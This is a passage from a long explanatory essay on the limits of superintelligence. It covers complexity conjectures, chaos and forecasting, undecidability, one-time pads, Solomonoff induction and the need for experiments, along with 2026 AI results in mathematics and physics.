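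Ordinary progress can be much more useful. A network designer might want the smallest group of radio stations that can pass messages among themselves and reach every other station directly. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) reduces the time needed to solve this problem for n stations from about 1.81ⁿ steps to 1.70ⁿ. Both are exponential, so the result refutes no famous conjecture. But for 100 stations the new bound is about 700 times lower, ignoring smaller factors.

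Breaking a cipher this way would be harder still. We can write the search for a 256-bit key as a 3-SAT puzzle, but it would have thousands of switches because it must describe every step of the cipher. With 10,000 switches, the running time claimed for the new algorithms would be about 2⁷³⁰⁰ steps even if C were 1, whereas trying every key takes only 2²⁵⁶. Impagliazzo told AFP (in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*) that the result isn't currently a security threat, though future extensions might require stronger encryption. He also said that a first breakthrough usually leads to improvements.

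### Which limits could still fall?

Hundreds of papers used ETH to argue that other problems can't be solved much faster. NDTV reports that Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in California, thought that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need re-examination. Brunner and colleagues think most of these results need only small changes. They suggest relying instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. They prove that this conjecture is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in about 2 to the power n^(1−ε) steps, for any ε above zero.

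The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out an exponent of n^0.99 but allows n/log n, so it is consistent with the new algorithms. It also preserves most of the older results in a slightly weaker form. For example, ETH implied that finding the shortest round trip through n points on a plane takes about 2 to the power √n steps in the worst case. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out any algorithm that takes 2 to the power n^0.49 steps.

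The Satisfiability Hypothesis could be false too, but 3-SAT might still be infeasible in practice. An algorithm that solved a puzzle with n switches in 2 to the power √n steps would refute the hypothesis, yet it would still take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹, for a puzzle with a million switches.

In October, AI systems apparently refuted ETH, a conjectured limit that most experts had accepted for 27 years. This gives believers in the strong claim some encouragement, since we shouldn't treat the other conjectured limits as permanent. But disproving a conjecture doesn't necessarily make anything easier to build. The refutation of ETH has not made any practical search faster, whereas SIKE, whose security was also only a conjecture, became useless within days of being broken.

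Later discoveries cannot overturn a correct proof. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that any method of playing perfect chess from every position on an n × n board, with more pieces as the board grows, takes exponential time. This holds whether or not P equals NP, and no system, however intelligent, could find a method that avoids exponential time.

A conjectured limit can also become a theorem. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs that VP and VNP differ, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). This is an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ, and it implies that some easily defined formulas can't be calculated efficiently using ordinary arithmetic. Both proofs have Lean versions, but there is no public record of a full review by mathematicians. The result wouldn't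 settle P versus NP, though Aaronson has said he feels for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ may not be far away.

Faster algorithms can even help prove limits. Wu and Wang use the new counting methods to show that certain problems need circuits with more than a given number of components. Roughly, if small circuits could solve those problems, a computer could check their answers by fast counting and then finish certain other calculations sooner than an existing theorem allows.

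But a theorem applies only to the problem it describes. The proof that Grover's method is the best possible doesn't rule out a faster attack on a cipher with a hidden weakness. The chess theorem is about how the difficulty grows with the size of the board, so it doesn't establish how hard it would be to play perfectly on the usual 8 × 8 board.

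## What can no intelligence predict or decide?

With unlimited computation, a superintelligence could search any finite list of designs, or even every possible key to a cipher. It still couldn't predict everything, because the accuracy of a prediction is limited by the measurements it starts from. It also couldn't answer every mathematical question, because for some kinds of question no method works every time.

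### How errors grow

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object at one instant. He wrote that if it could also analyse all this information, it would know the entire past and future. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply that nobody can have exact information, and that in some systems approximate information soon becomes useless.

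They are talking about chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If someone's initial measurement is wrong by δ₀, then after time t their prediction will be wrong by roughly

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The formula holds while the error is still small compared with the system. If a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, it lasts for a time of (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀). Measuring k times more precisely therefore adds (ln k)/λ to the forecast, however good the measurements already were.

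*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives the simple example of squaring a number, subtracting 1.9, and repeating with the result. If two starting numbers differ by 10⁻¹⁰, their results stay close for about 49 steps. If the difference is a million times smaller, they stay close for about 74 steps, only one and a half times as long.

### A game of pinball

Heninger (2023) applies the same idea to a simplified game of pinball. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, and the player tries to keep a ball bouncing among them. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between each pair of disks is 5 centimetres.

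Two balls a tiny distance d apart travel side by side towards a disk of radius R. Because the disk is curved, they bounce off in directions that differ by at least 2d/R radians. After crossing the gap L to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d. After N bounces, the distance is at least 5ᴺd. Balls that started an atom's width apart, or 10⁻¹⁰ metres, would be at least 2.4 centimetres apart after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the middle while the other missed it completely.

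Predicting each extra bounce requires five times more precision. A camera that located the ball to within a thousandth of a millimetre would let us predict about six bounces. Making it 10,000 times more precise, so that it located the ball to within the width of an atom, would add only about six more.

Heninger thinks no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can know both the ball's position and its velocity. That limit is too strict for such a heavy object. Gravitational-wave detectors already track 40-kilogram mirrors to much less than the width of a proton. If the ball weighed 80 grams and moved at a metre per second, the uncertainty principle alone would allow about 20 bounces. But the higher figure supports his main point, since a measurement millions of times more precise would still add only about ten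 bounces.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, detailed weather simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. They don't hedge this claim, but meteorologists still disagree about how far ahead forecasts could ever reach.

The traditional two-week limit on weather forecasting dates to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later estimates mostly range from about 15 to 23 days. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran GraphCast, an AI weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020 and adjusted the initial conditions to fit the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent. In a smaller set of runs that used more precise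 arithmetic, the model kept some skill for 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the outcome. Some of the adjustments also seem to compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim used the same adjusted conditions in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, they reduced the error by only 21 per cent at best.

The atmosphere may also have a limit beyond which better measurements cannot extend a forecast, although the exponential formula implies no such limit. The air contains swirls of many sizes, and errors in small swirls grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in precision may gain less time than the last. Suppose that halving the initial error gains two days, halving it again gains one day, and the next halving gains half a day. If this pattern continued, the total gain would never exceed four days. Some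 meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The models learn how those motions affect large-scale weather on average, without the errors that come from tracking each one. A version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time makes useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead. A version that advances one hour at a time behaves more like the real atmosphere, but its forecasts are useful only up to 2 days ahead. Vonich and Hakim's long forecasts may therefore be partly due to errors growing more slowly in GraphCast than in the real atmosphere.

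The success of these models is also a reason not to set limits too confidently. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Current AI models do it with about 40 years. Even so, this research doesn't suggest that anyone could forecast the weather on a particular afternoon next year.

### How predictable is a brain?

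Heninger and Johnson are more cautious about brains. They think it "likely" that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict, and "plausible" that some human abilities depend on chaos amplifying atomic-scale events.

AI Impacts' review *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and orderly behaviour at every scale, from single neurons to the whole brain. If a light flashes slowly, for example, the retina responds the same way to every flash. Above 9 flashes a second its response repeats only every second flash, above 12 it repeats every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. Electrical recordings of the whole brain show clear chaos during epileptic seizures, when uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic too.

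Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of twenty people over 3 to 12 days. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted what they were doing, with bursts of chaotic activity when their behaviour changed. This suggests that a superintelligence could often predict roughly what a person would do, but not exactly when they would stop or what they would think of next. AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict or control a brain. That is probably right, but persuading or deceiving people would take much less than complete prediction.

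Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos could make it far harder, or even impossible, to emulate a brain on an ordinary computer. A commenter in the online discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that whatever enables people to travel to the Moon must work systematically, so a computer could copy it. If the brain also needs chaos, random numbers could probably replace it. The emulation's thoughts would soon differ from the original's, but it could still be a working mind, just as a simulated storm can be realistic without matching any real storm.

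*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) argues that a chaotic neuron might have no accurate simplified model. A brain emulation might then have to include the neuron's proteins, or even their atoms. The paper cites an estimate that simulating the random motion of a brain's molecules would take 10⁴³ arithmetic operations per second. An emulation that detailed would need an enormous amount of computation, but chaos wouldn't make it impossible.

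### Predicting, controlling and building

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* goes much further than Heninger and Johnson. It treats intelligence as the ability to predict the future and plan accordingly, and concludes that superintelligent machines might be only minimally better than humans, if at all.

This doesn't follow, partly because a small advantage in prediction can have large effects. The paper estimates that a chess player who found a better move than their opponent 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games. The argument would also have applied to humans a thousand years ago, whose world was just as chaotic, yet their descendants learned to make vaccines and aeroplanes. A sceptic who claims that a superintelligence could do little better than us would have to show that people have already found most of the predictable patterns worth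 finding.

An unpredictable system can also sometimes be controlled. In the discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a reviewer quotes Gwern Branwen's point that professional players can keep a ball in play for days. Heninger had already explained that they do this partly by catching the ball with the flippers, aiming it at ramps that return it to them, and keeping it away from the chaotic parts of the table.

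A player with reactions fast enough to nudge the ball after every bounce could control it even among the disks. An error of one millimetre would grow to about five by the next disk, and the player would then reduce it to one again. They could keep the ball on a chosen path for thousands of bounces without predicting more than one bounce ahead or measuring anything to the width of an atom.

Engineers use fast feedback like this to hold the hot, turbulent plasma in a fusion reactor. Sometimes they can stabilize a system without measuring it. For example, a pendulum will balance upside down if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough.

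Chaos limits control as well as prediction. AI Impacts notes that a controller must correct each error before it grows too large, and must be able to act on whatever the chaos is amplifying. To control every detail of a brain, the controller might have to adjust individual molecules deep inside the head. It would also lose control once it lost contact with the system, because the errors would immediately start growing again.

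Many machines can work without anyone predicting or controlling the details. In an industrial mixer, nobody can predict where a particular grain of sugar will go, because the flow is turbulent, but that turbulence also spreads the sugar evenly through the liquid. The mixer's designers only have to predict an average. Averages are often predictable in chaotic systems, although Heninger and Johnson warn that in some of them the averages also change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

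If a design depends on unpredictable details, engineers can usually change it so that it doesn't. The voltages in a computer chip, for example, vary slightly all the time, but its circuits push each one back towards the value for 0 or 1. Small errors therefore shrink, and the same program gives the same result every time.

### Programs that nobody can check

Some questions have no general answer even with perfect information. One example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given computer program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that this problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers every case correctly, however long it runs.

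To see why, suppose somebody had written a perfect checker. We could then write a program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if we gave it its own text. If the answer is yes, our program runs for ever. If the answer is no, it stops. When we give our program its own text, it does the opposite of the checker's answer, so the checker wasn't perfect.

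We can run a program to see whether it stops, but even on a faster computer, a program that is still running after a billion years might stop the next day.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result to almost any question about what a program computes. No method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever give a wrong answer. But many individual programs are easy to check, and programmers can write software in a form that makes checking easier. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. A practical checker can also reject any program it can't verify.

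Turing's theorem applies to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so without outside input it must eventually stop or start repeating itself, and whether it will stop is decidable in principle. But a computer with one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, and nobody could wait for it to run through them all.

Kurt Gödel had found a related limit on proof in 1931. His theorem implies that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for basic arithmetic and a computer could list them, then some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms.

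Turing's result helps explain why. Suppose some axioms had only true consequences and settled whether every program stops. A computer could then list all the proofs until it found one that settled whether a given program stops, which would solve the halting problem. A superintelligence could adopt more axioms and prove more, but it would need some reason to trust them, and the new set would also leave some questions unsettled.

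### Materials whose properties nobody can calculate

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) showed that a basic question in physics, whether a material is gapped or gapless, is also undecidable in general. A material's spectral gap is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. Physicists call a material gapped if this difference stays above some fixed amount however large the material is. In a gapless material, the energies just above the lowest one merge into a continuous range. The gap determines much of how a material behaves at very low temperatures.

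"Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" concerns idealised materials in which identical quantum particles sit on an endless square grid. Each particle interacts only with its nearest neighbours, by the same rules everywhere, so a few small tables of numbers describe the whole material. For every whole number n, the paper gives a material that is gapped if a certain program stops on input n and gapless if it runs for ever. An algorithm that could tell which of these materials are gapped would therefore solve the halting problem.

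To do this, they encoded the entire history of a computation in the material's lowest-energy state, an idea that goes back to Richard Feynman. They then added a small energy cost for the step at which the program stops. With only one copy of the computation, this cost would shrink towards zero as the material grew. They therefore used a tiling pattern that contains squares of ever larger sizes and put a copy along one edge of each square. If the program stops, a larger material contains more squares large enough for it to finish, and the small costs add up. They used this difference in energy to control whether the material has a gap.

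They also proved a counterpart to Gödel's theorem. For any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, there is a material of this kind for which the axioms neither prove nor disprove that a gap exists. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, 2018) extended the main result to chains of particles, and *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) extended it to models with rotational symmetry.

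All these results are about what happens as a material grows without limit. A computer can calculate the energy levels of a finite grid and subtract the lowest from the next, although the work grows exponentially with the number of particles. But no finite sample shows what a larger one will do. If the encoded program takes an extremely long time to stop, a grid could look gapless at every size anyone tested and then become gapped at a size nobody could reach.

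A real piece of material has finitely many atoms, so this problem doesn't arise for it. Experimenters can estimate its gap by measuring the smallest amount of energy it absorbs. Physicists have also proved that some infinite models have a gap and others don't. As with computer programs, the theorem rules out a method that works in every case but doesn't prevent anyone from solving particular cases.

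Some undecidable materials are also extremely delicate. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) studied the chains that Bausch and colleagues constructed. Marker particles divide each chain into segments, and the chain gains an energy bonus for each segment. The bonus shrinks so fast with segment length that for eight particles it is at most about 10⁻⁷⁷ in the model's units.

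Castilla-Castellano and Lucia added a small energy cost, ε, for each marker. They proved that, however small ε is, a computer can determine whether any chain in the family has a gap by checking chains up to some finite length. Real materials always have imperfections, so this result makes it less likely that anyone will find an undecidable chain in a laboratory. But the proof covers only one family of chains and one kind of disturbance, so other undecidable materials might remain undecidable when disturbed.

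### Which technologies do these limits exclude?

Because weather is chaotic, no machine could predict it exactly a year ahead just by observing it. A civilisation that controlled the weather might be able to announce next year's rain, but only by continually correcting the atmosphere to make the announcement come true. Exact long-range predictions of a particular person's thoughts are probably impossible too, though the evidence for that is weaker.

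Turing's theorem rules out a program that can tell whether any given program will halt, and the work on spectral gaps rules out one that can calculate the gap of every idealised material. A device that wasn't a computer in Turing's sense might be able to solve these problems, but no known physical process would allow anyone to build one.

None of these machines is a counterexample to the strong claim, which covers only feasible technologies. A perfect program checker, like a ruler-and-compass method for trisecting every angle, is impossible because its description is contradictory. The exact weather forecaster cannot be built because it would need measurements more precise than physics allows.

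Most technologies don't depend on such machines. A new medicine has to work in patients, but its developers don't have to predict the path of every molecule in the blood. A new superconductor has to work in finite pieces, and its inventor doesn't need a method that works for every imaginable material. Even when engineers can't calculate whether a design will work, they can still build it and test it.

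## How much has to be learned from experiment?

Engineers test their designs because they can't work everything out in advance. A superintelligence could work out far more than they can, so it might need fewer tests. But it would still need new evidence to learn anything it couldn't infer from the evidence it already had.

### A message that no mind can recover

A one-time pad is a list of random numbers at least as long as the message it protects. The sender moves each letter along the alphabet by the next number on the pad, and the recipient uses an identical pad to move it back. Suppose both then burn their pads, and only the encrypted word KQZB is left. If the pad read 6, 16, 7, 8, the message was EAST. If it read 14, 12, 7, 8, the message was WEST. For any four-letter word, exactly one pad turns it into KQZB, and every pad was equally likely. The encrypted word therefore reveals nothing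 about the message except its length, as Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s.

With unlimited computation, a superintelligence could break an ordinary cipher by trying every key and recognising the right one. This wouldn't work on a one-time pad, because trying every key would produce every possible message of the same length, with no way to tell which was the real one.

A superintelligence could still look for other evidence. The recipient might remember the message, or do something that gives it away. In the 1940s a Soviet agency printed some pad pages twice, and American codebreakers used the repeats to read parts of about 3,000 secret messages. But if the pad was random and used only once, and no other trace of the message survives, the message can't be recovered.

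Shannon's theory also contains a more general result, the data-processing inequality. Under this inequality, calculation cannot add to the information a set of data contains about the source that produced it. Calculation can make that information much easier to use, which is often what people need.

### Laws that leave no trace

The same limit applies to the laws of physics. If two theories predict the same readings for every measurement made so far, those measurements can't show which theory is true. According to relativity, motion alone slows a clock by about one part in three trillion at 250 metres per second, about the speed of an airliner. A nineteenth-century ship's clock, accurate to perhaps one part in a million, could not have detected this. Einstein's evidence came mainly from the behaviour of light and electricity, so a law that can't be detected in one set of data may still be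 clear from another.

Genewein and colleagues ask what a modern AI model could discover if it were trained on as much text as today, but the text contained only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism.

A better mind might invent the concepts, as people eventually did, but it would still lack most of the evidence. The best astronomical records of that period were Tycho Brahe's, which gave a planet's position to within about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. Under general relativity, Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century more than under Newton's theory. Over the 20 years of Tycho's main observations, the difference is about 9 arcseconds, a seventh of his typical error.

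It is less clear how many technologies depend on undiscovered laws. Suppose some law matters only when particles collide at the Planck energy, where physicists expect gravity and quantum theory to combine. A collider that reached this energy with the Large Hadron Collider's magnets would have to be about 2,600 light-years around, compared with the LHC's 27 kilometres, so a superintelligence might never test such a law directly. But a device that works under ordinary conditions can depend only on laws that make a difference under those conditions, and a sufficiently careful experiment could in principle detect that difference.

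Knowing the basic laws that govern ordinary matter is a good reply to the worry about exotic physics, but it doesn't remove the need for experiments. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that became superconducting at a higher temperature than almost anyone expected. Physicists had known the basic laws governing its electrons for decades, but nobody had worked out that these laws implied such a material. A superintelligence might have been able to calculate it. Other facts, such as which proteins a human liver makes, depend on the accidents of evolution, so someone has to discover them by observation.

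### How little evidence could be enough?

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method for learning from data. It treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data, and gives shorter programs more weight. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the starting weight.

Suppose the world produces a sequence of 0s and 1s according to some fixed program K bits long. Before each digit, the predictor adds up the weights of the programs that predict a 0 and of those that predict a 1, and chooses the digit with the larger total. Whenever it is wrong, it discards every program that was also wrong, which removes at least half of the remaining weight. After m mistakes, at most 2⁻ᵐ of the weight is left. But the true program is never wrong, so its weight of 2⁻ᴷ always remains. The predictor can therefore make at most K mistakes, however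 long the sequence is.

Solomonoff proved a similar result for worlds that involve chance. Let Mₜ be the probability his method gives to the next digit being 1, and let μₜ be the true probability. Then

Σ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K

where the sum runs over every digit, E means the average over everything the world might produce, and K is now the length of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities. The total expected error is finite even if the predictor goes on for ever. Genewein and colleagues add that, averaged over all computable worlds, no other method learns from less data.

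This result supports the view that a superintelligence would need little evidence. The equations of known physics fit on a few pages. If a program for them took 10,000 bits, which is only a guess, the predictor in the simple version would make at most 10,000 mistakes before it predicted perfectly. By comparison, a single uncompressed picture from a cheap webcam contains more than seven million bits.

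However, the true program has to describe everything predictable about the data, which includes much more than the laws of physics. The human genome alone contains about six billion bits before compression. Learning biology might therefore take far more evidence than learning physics, even though living things obey the same laws.

The bound also limits only the number of mistakes, not when they happen. If all the data come from slow-moving objects, the programs for Newton's mechanics and for relativity predict the same rounded measurements. The predictor can be right a trillion times in a row without learning which is true, then make its first mistake on data from a particle accelerator. Under conditions that nobody has tested, Solomonoff's method can predict only by relying on the simplest program that fits the data so far.

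No computer can run it either. Some programs never produce their next digit, and no general method can identify them all, because the halting problem is undecidable. Real systems have to approximate it, and the bound doesn't automatically apply to them.

AIXI, the ideal agent behind the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, combines Solomonoff's predictor with planning, so it can choose its own experiments. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it explores when it expects the information to help it earn more reward later, and stops once it is sure enough. But Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI can start with weights that make it expect disaster from anything unfamiliar. It may then never explore and never find out that it was wrong. So even an ideally intelligent agent can miss a discovery because it judges the experiment too risky.

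### Three pictures of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gave the best-known argument that a fast mind could do without most experiments. His 2008 story *That Alien Message* describes a civilisation of very clever people who receive a slow message from another universe. Each part of the message contains little data, but they have years to study it. They work out the senders' physics, realise that they live in the senders' computer, and eventually escape, all in what is almost no time for the senders.

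Yudkowsky also claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity as one hypothesis by the third frame, though it might consider Newton's theory more likely.

That is a reasonable claim about an ideal reasoner, but the pictures provide little evidence for relativity. Three of them are just enough to calculate one acceleration. Near the Earth, relativity changes the apple's motion by roughly one part in a billion, which over a one-metre fall is about a millionth of a pixel's width. Any preference for relativity would have to come from its simplicity or from other evidence.

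Testing the idea would then be much easier than thinking of it. In 1977, engineers launched a navigation satellite with an atomic clock and left its correction for relativity switched off for about 20 days. Relativity predicted that the clock would run fast by 446.5 parts in a trillion, and the engineers measured 442.5. A mind that already had the right hypothesis would need only a few experiments like this one, but without them it would be guessing.

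Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, made the opposite case in the same year. He was attacking the idea that superintelligence would bring nearly instant progress, and he used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as ageing and disease. He argued that nobody can discover how cells age just by thinking about it, because the necessary facts aren't yet in any library, and experiments on cells and people take time.

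Kelly is right that the libraries are incomplete, but they also contain unnoticed discoveries. In 2025 José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist how one kind of genetic parasite spreads between different species of bacteria, a question they had already answered in unpublished experiments. Within two days the system's top suggestion was the answer they had taken years to reach, that the parasites borrow tails from several different viruses. The system had access to a 2023 paper in which the team had published a large clue, but it found the right idea without a new experiment. The researchers recognised the idea as right because they had already done the experiments.

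Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between Yudkowsky's and Kelly's. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task. He lists five things that can limit those returns: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems that are inherently hard to predict, rules and habits that people won't change quickly, and the laws of physics. His example of missing data is particle physics, where he doubts that a superintelligence given today's measurements could do much more than speed up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

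Amodei is more optimistic about biology, and predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He points out that researchers had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. His company sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in this forecast, but his example shows that existing evidence can go unused for a long time.

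We can check what his forecast requires. Suppose that a fraction s of a project's time is spent on experiments that nobody can shorten, and that AI makes everything else k times faster. The whole project then becomes 1/(s + (1 − s)/k) times faster, which approaches 1/s as k grows. If these experiments take a fifth of the time, even an infinitely fast AI can't make the project more than five times faster. A tenfold gain is possible only if they take less than a tenth of the project's present length.

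Genewein and colleagues make a similar argument about AI research. They cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If recent trends continued, the cost of computation would fall enough in a little over a year to run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money. But they note that extra artificial researchers add only thinking, and that confirming a new physical law or biological mechanism can still take as long as chemical reactions and organisms require. If AI needs to form new concepts from raw observation to advance, its intelligence might grow only as fast as experimental science.

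These delays mostly affect the claim that a superintelligence would have every feasible technology *soon*. The strong claim has no deadline, so it allows for a system that waits 40 years for an experiment to finish. Lack of evidence would defeat the strong claim only if some technology depended on an experiment that nobody could ever perform or afford.

### Can better experiments replace slow ones?

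A superintelligence could choose its experiments far better than people do. Suppose one of 1,000 vials contains an active drug, and a cell culture takes a week to react to it. Testing one vial each week could take almost 20 years. Instead, we can give each vial a ten-digit binary number and set up ten cultures. The first culture gets a drop from every vial whose first digit is 1, the second from every vial whose second digit is 1, and so on. After one week, we can read the active vial's number from which cultures reacted.

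Nobody could guarantee an answer with fewer than ten cultures, because nine yes-or-no results can form only 512 patterns, too few to distinguish every possible answer. A cleverer experimenter can get close to this kind of minimum but can't go below it.

Real results are also noisy. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a treatment's effect by the usual standard, each of the two groups in a trial needs about 16(σ/δ)² patients, where δ is the average effect and σ measures how much patients vary. If δ is a fifth of σ, each group needs 400 people, and if the effect is half as large, it needs 1,600. A superintelligence could reduce σ by measuring more precisely or choosing more similar patients, but it couldn't get the same certainty from a handful of people who vary widely.

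Running experiments in parallel doesn't shorten any of them. To find out directly whether a drug taken at 50 prevents deaths at 90, researchers have to wait 40 years, even with a million volunteers. They can look for an early sign instead, but they need evidence that the sign is reliable. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. Two of the drugs did suppress them, but when researchers tested these drugs against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died over an average of about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo.

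Simulation works well when scientists know the relevant laws and have enough computing power. It can show what those laws imply, but it can't reveal that they are wrong or supply missing facts about a patient. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes in minutes, but DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had spent half a century measuring.

Researchers can also study smaller systems that change faster. A nematode worm lives for about three weeks, so a laboratory can observe many lifetimes in a year. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon and her colleagues found that changing one gene doubled the worms' lifespan. Related changes in mice have a much smaller effect, and nobody knows whether they would lengthen human life. Fast systems are a good source of ideas about slow ones, but someone eventually has to test those ideas on the slow system.

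Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* uses a definition of intelligence that fits this dispute well: the ability to learn from as few observations as possible which actions will work. Sotala points out that limits on prediction don't imply that humans are anywhere near them. Yudkowsky's argument relies on a gap between human ability and those limits. The size of the gap probably varies by field, and the results of 2026 give some idea of how much.

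### Mathematics without measurement

A mathematician can work from agreed axioms without measuring anything, so a lack of experiments can't hold an AI back in mathematics. The year's most famous result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time.

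OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), announced on 8 September, presents a proof in which a fluid begins at rest and a smooth outside force pushes it into a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model together found the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. Another model spent 17 hours turning it into a computer-checked Lean proof. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

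The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and the proof relies heavily on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already learned to combine an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their method needed a force that wasn't smooth, but the official problem requires a smooth one, and the AI supplied this missing step.

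Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the official problem. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. For its million-dollar prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

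In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three preprints a day later because a single sign error had ruined an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be right or fixable, but expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, without which outsiders cannot calculate a success rate. The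 company says there are thousands of them.

The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came later the same month. Even if many of the smaller results turned out to be wrong, AI systems would have produced a remarkable amount of new mathematics without experiments.

Some theoretical physics works in a similar way. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) describes a calculation about gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. Physicists worked out the first few cases by hand, and the expressions quickly became enormous. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, noticed a pattern and guessed a formula for every case. A version of the same model with extra tools then proved the formula in about 12 hours. The physicists, who had chosen the problem and realised where to look, checked the formula against known equations.

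Neither kind of result replaces measurement. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, but real water consists of molecules and can't move infinitely fast. Since the proof is about what the equations imply, only an experiment can show how closely a real fluid follows them.

### AI in the laboratory

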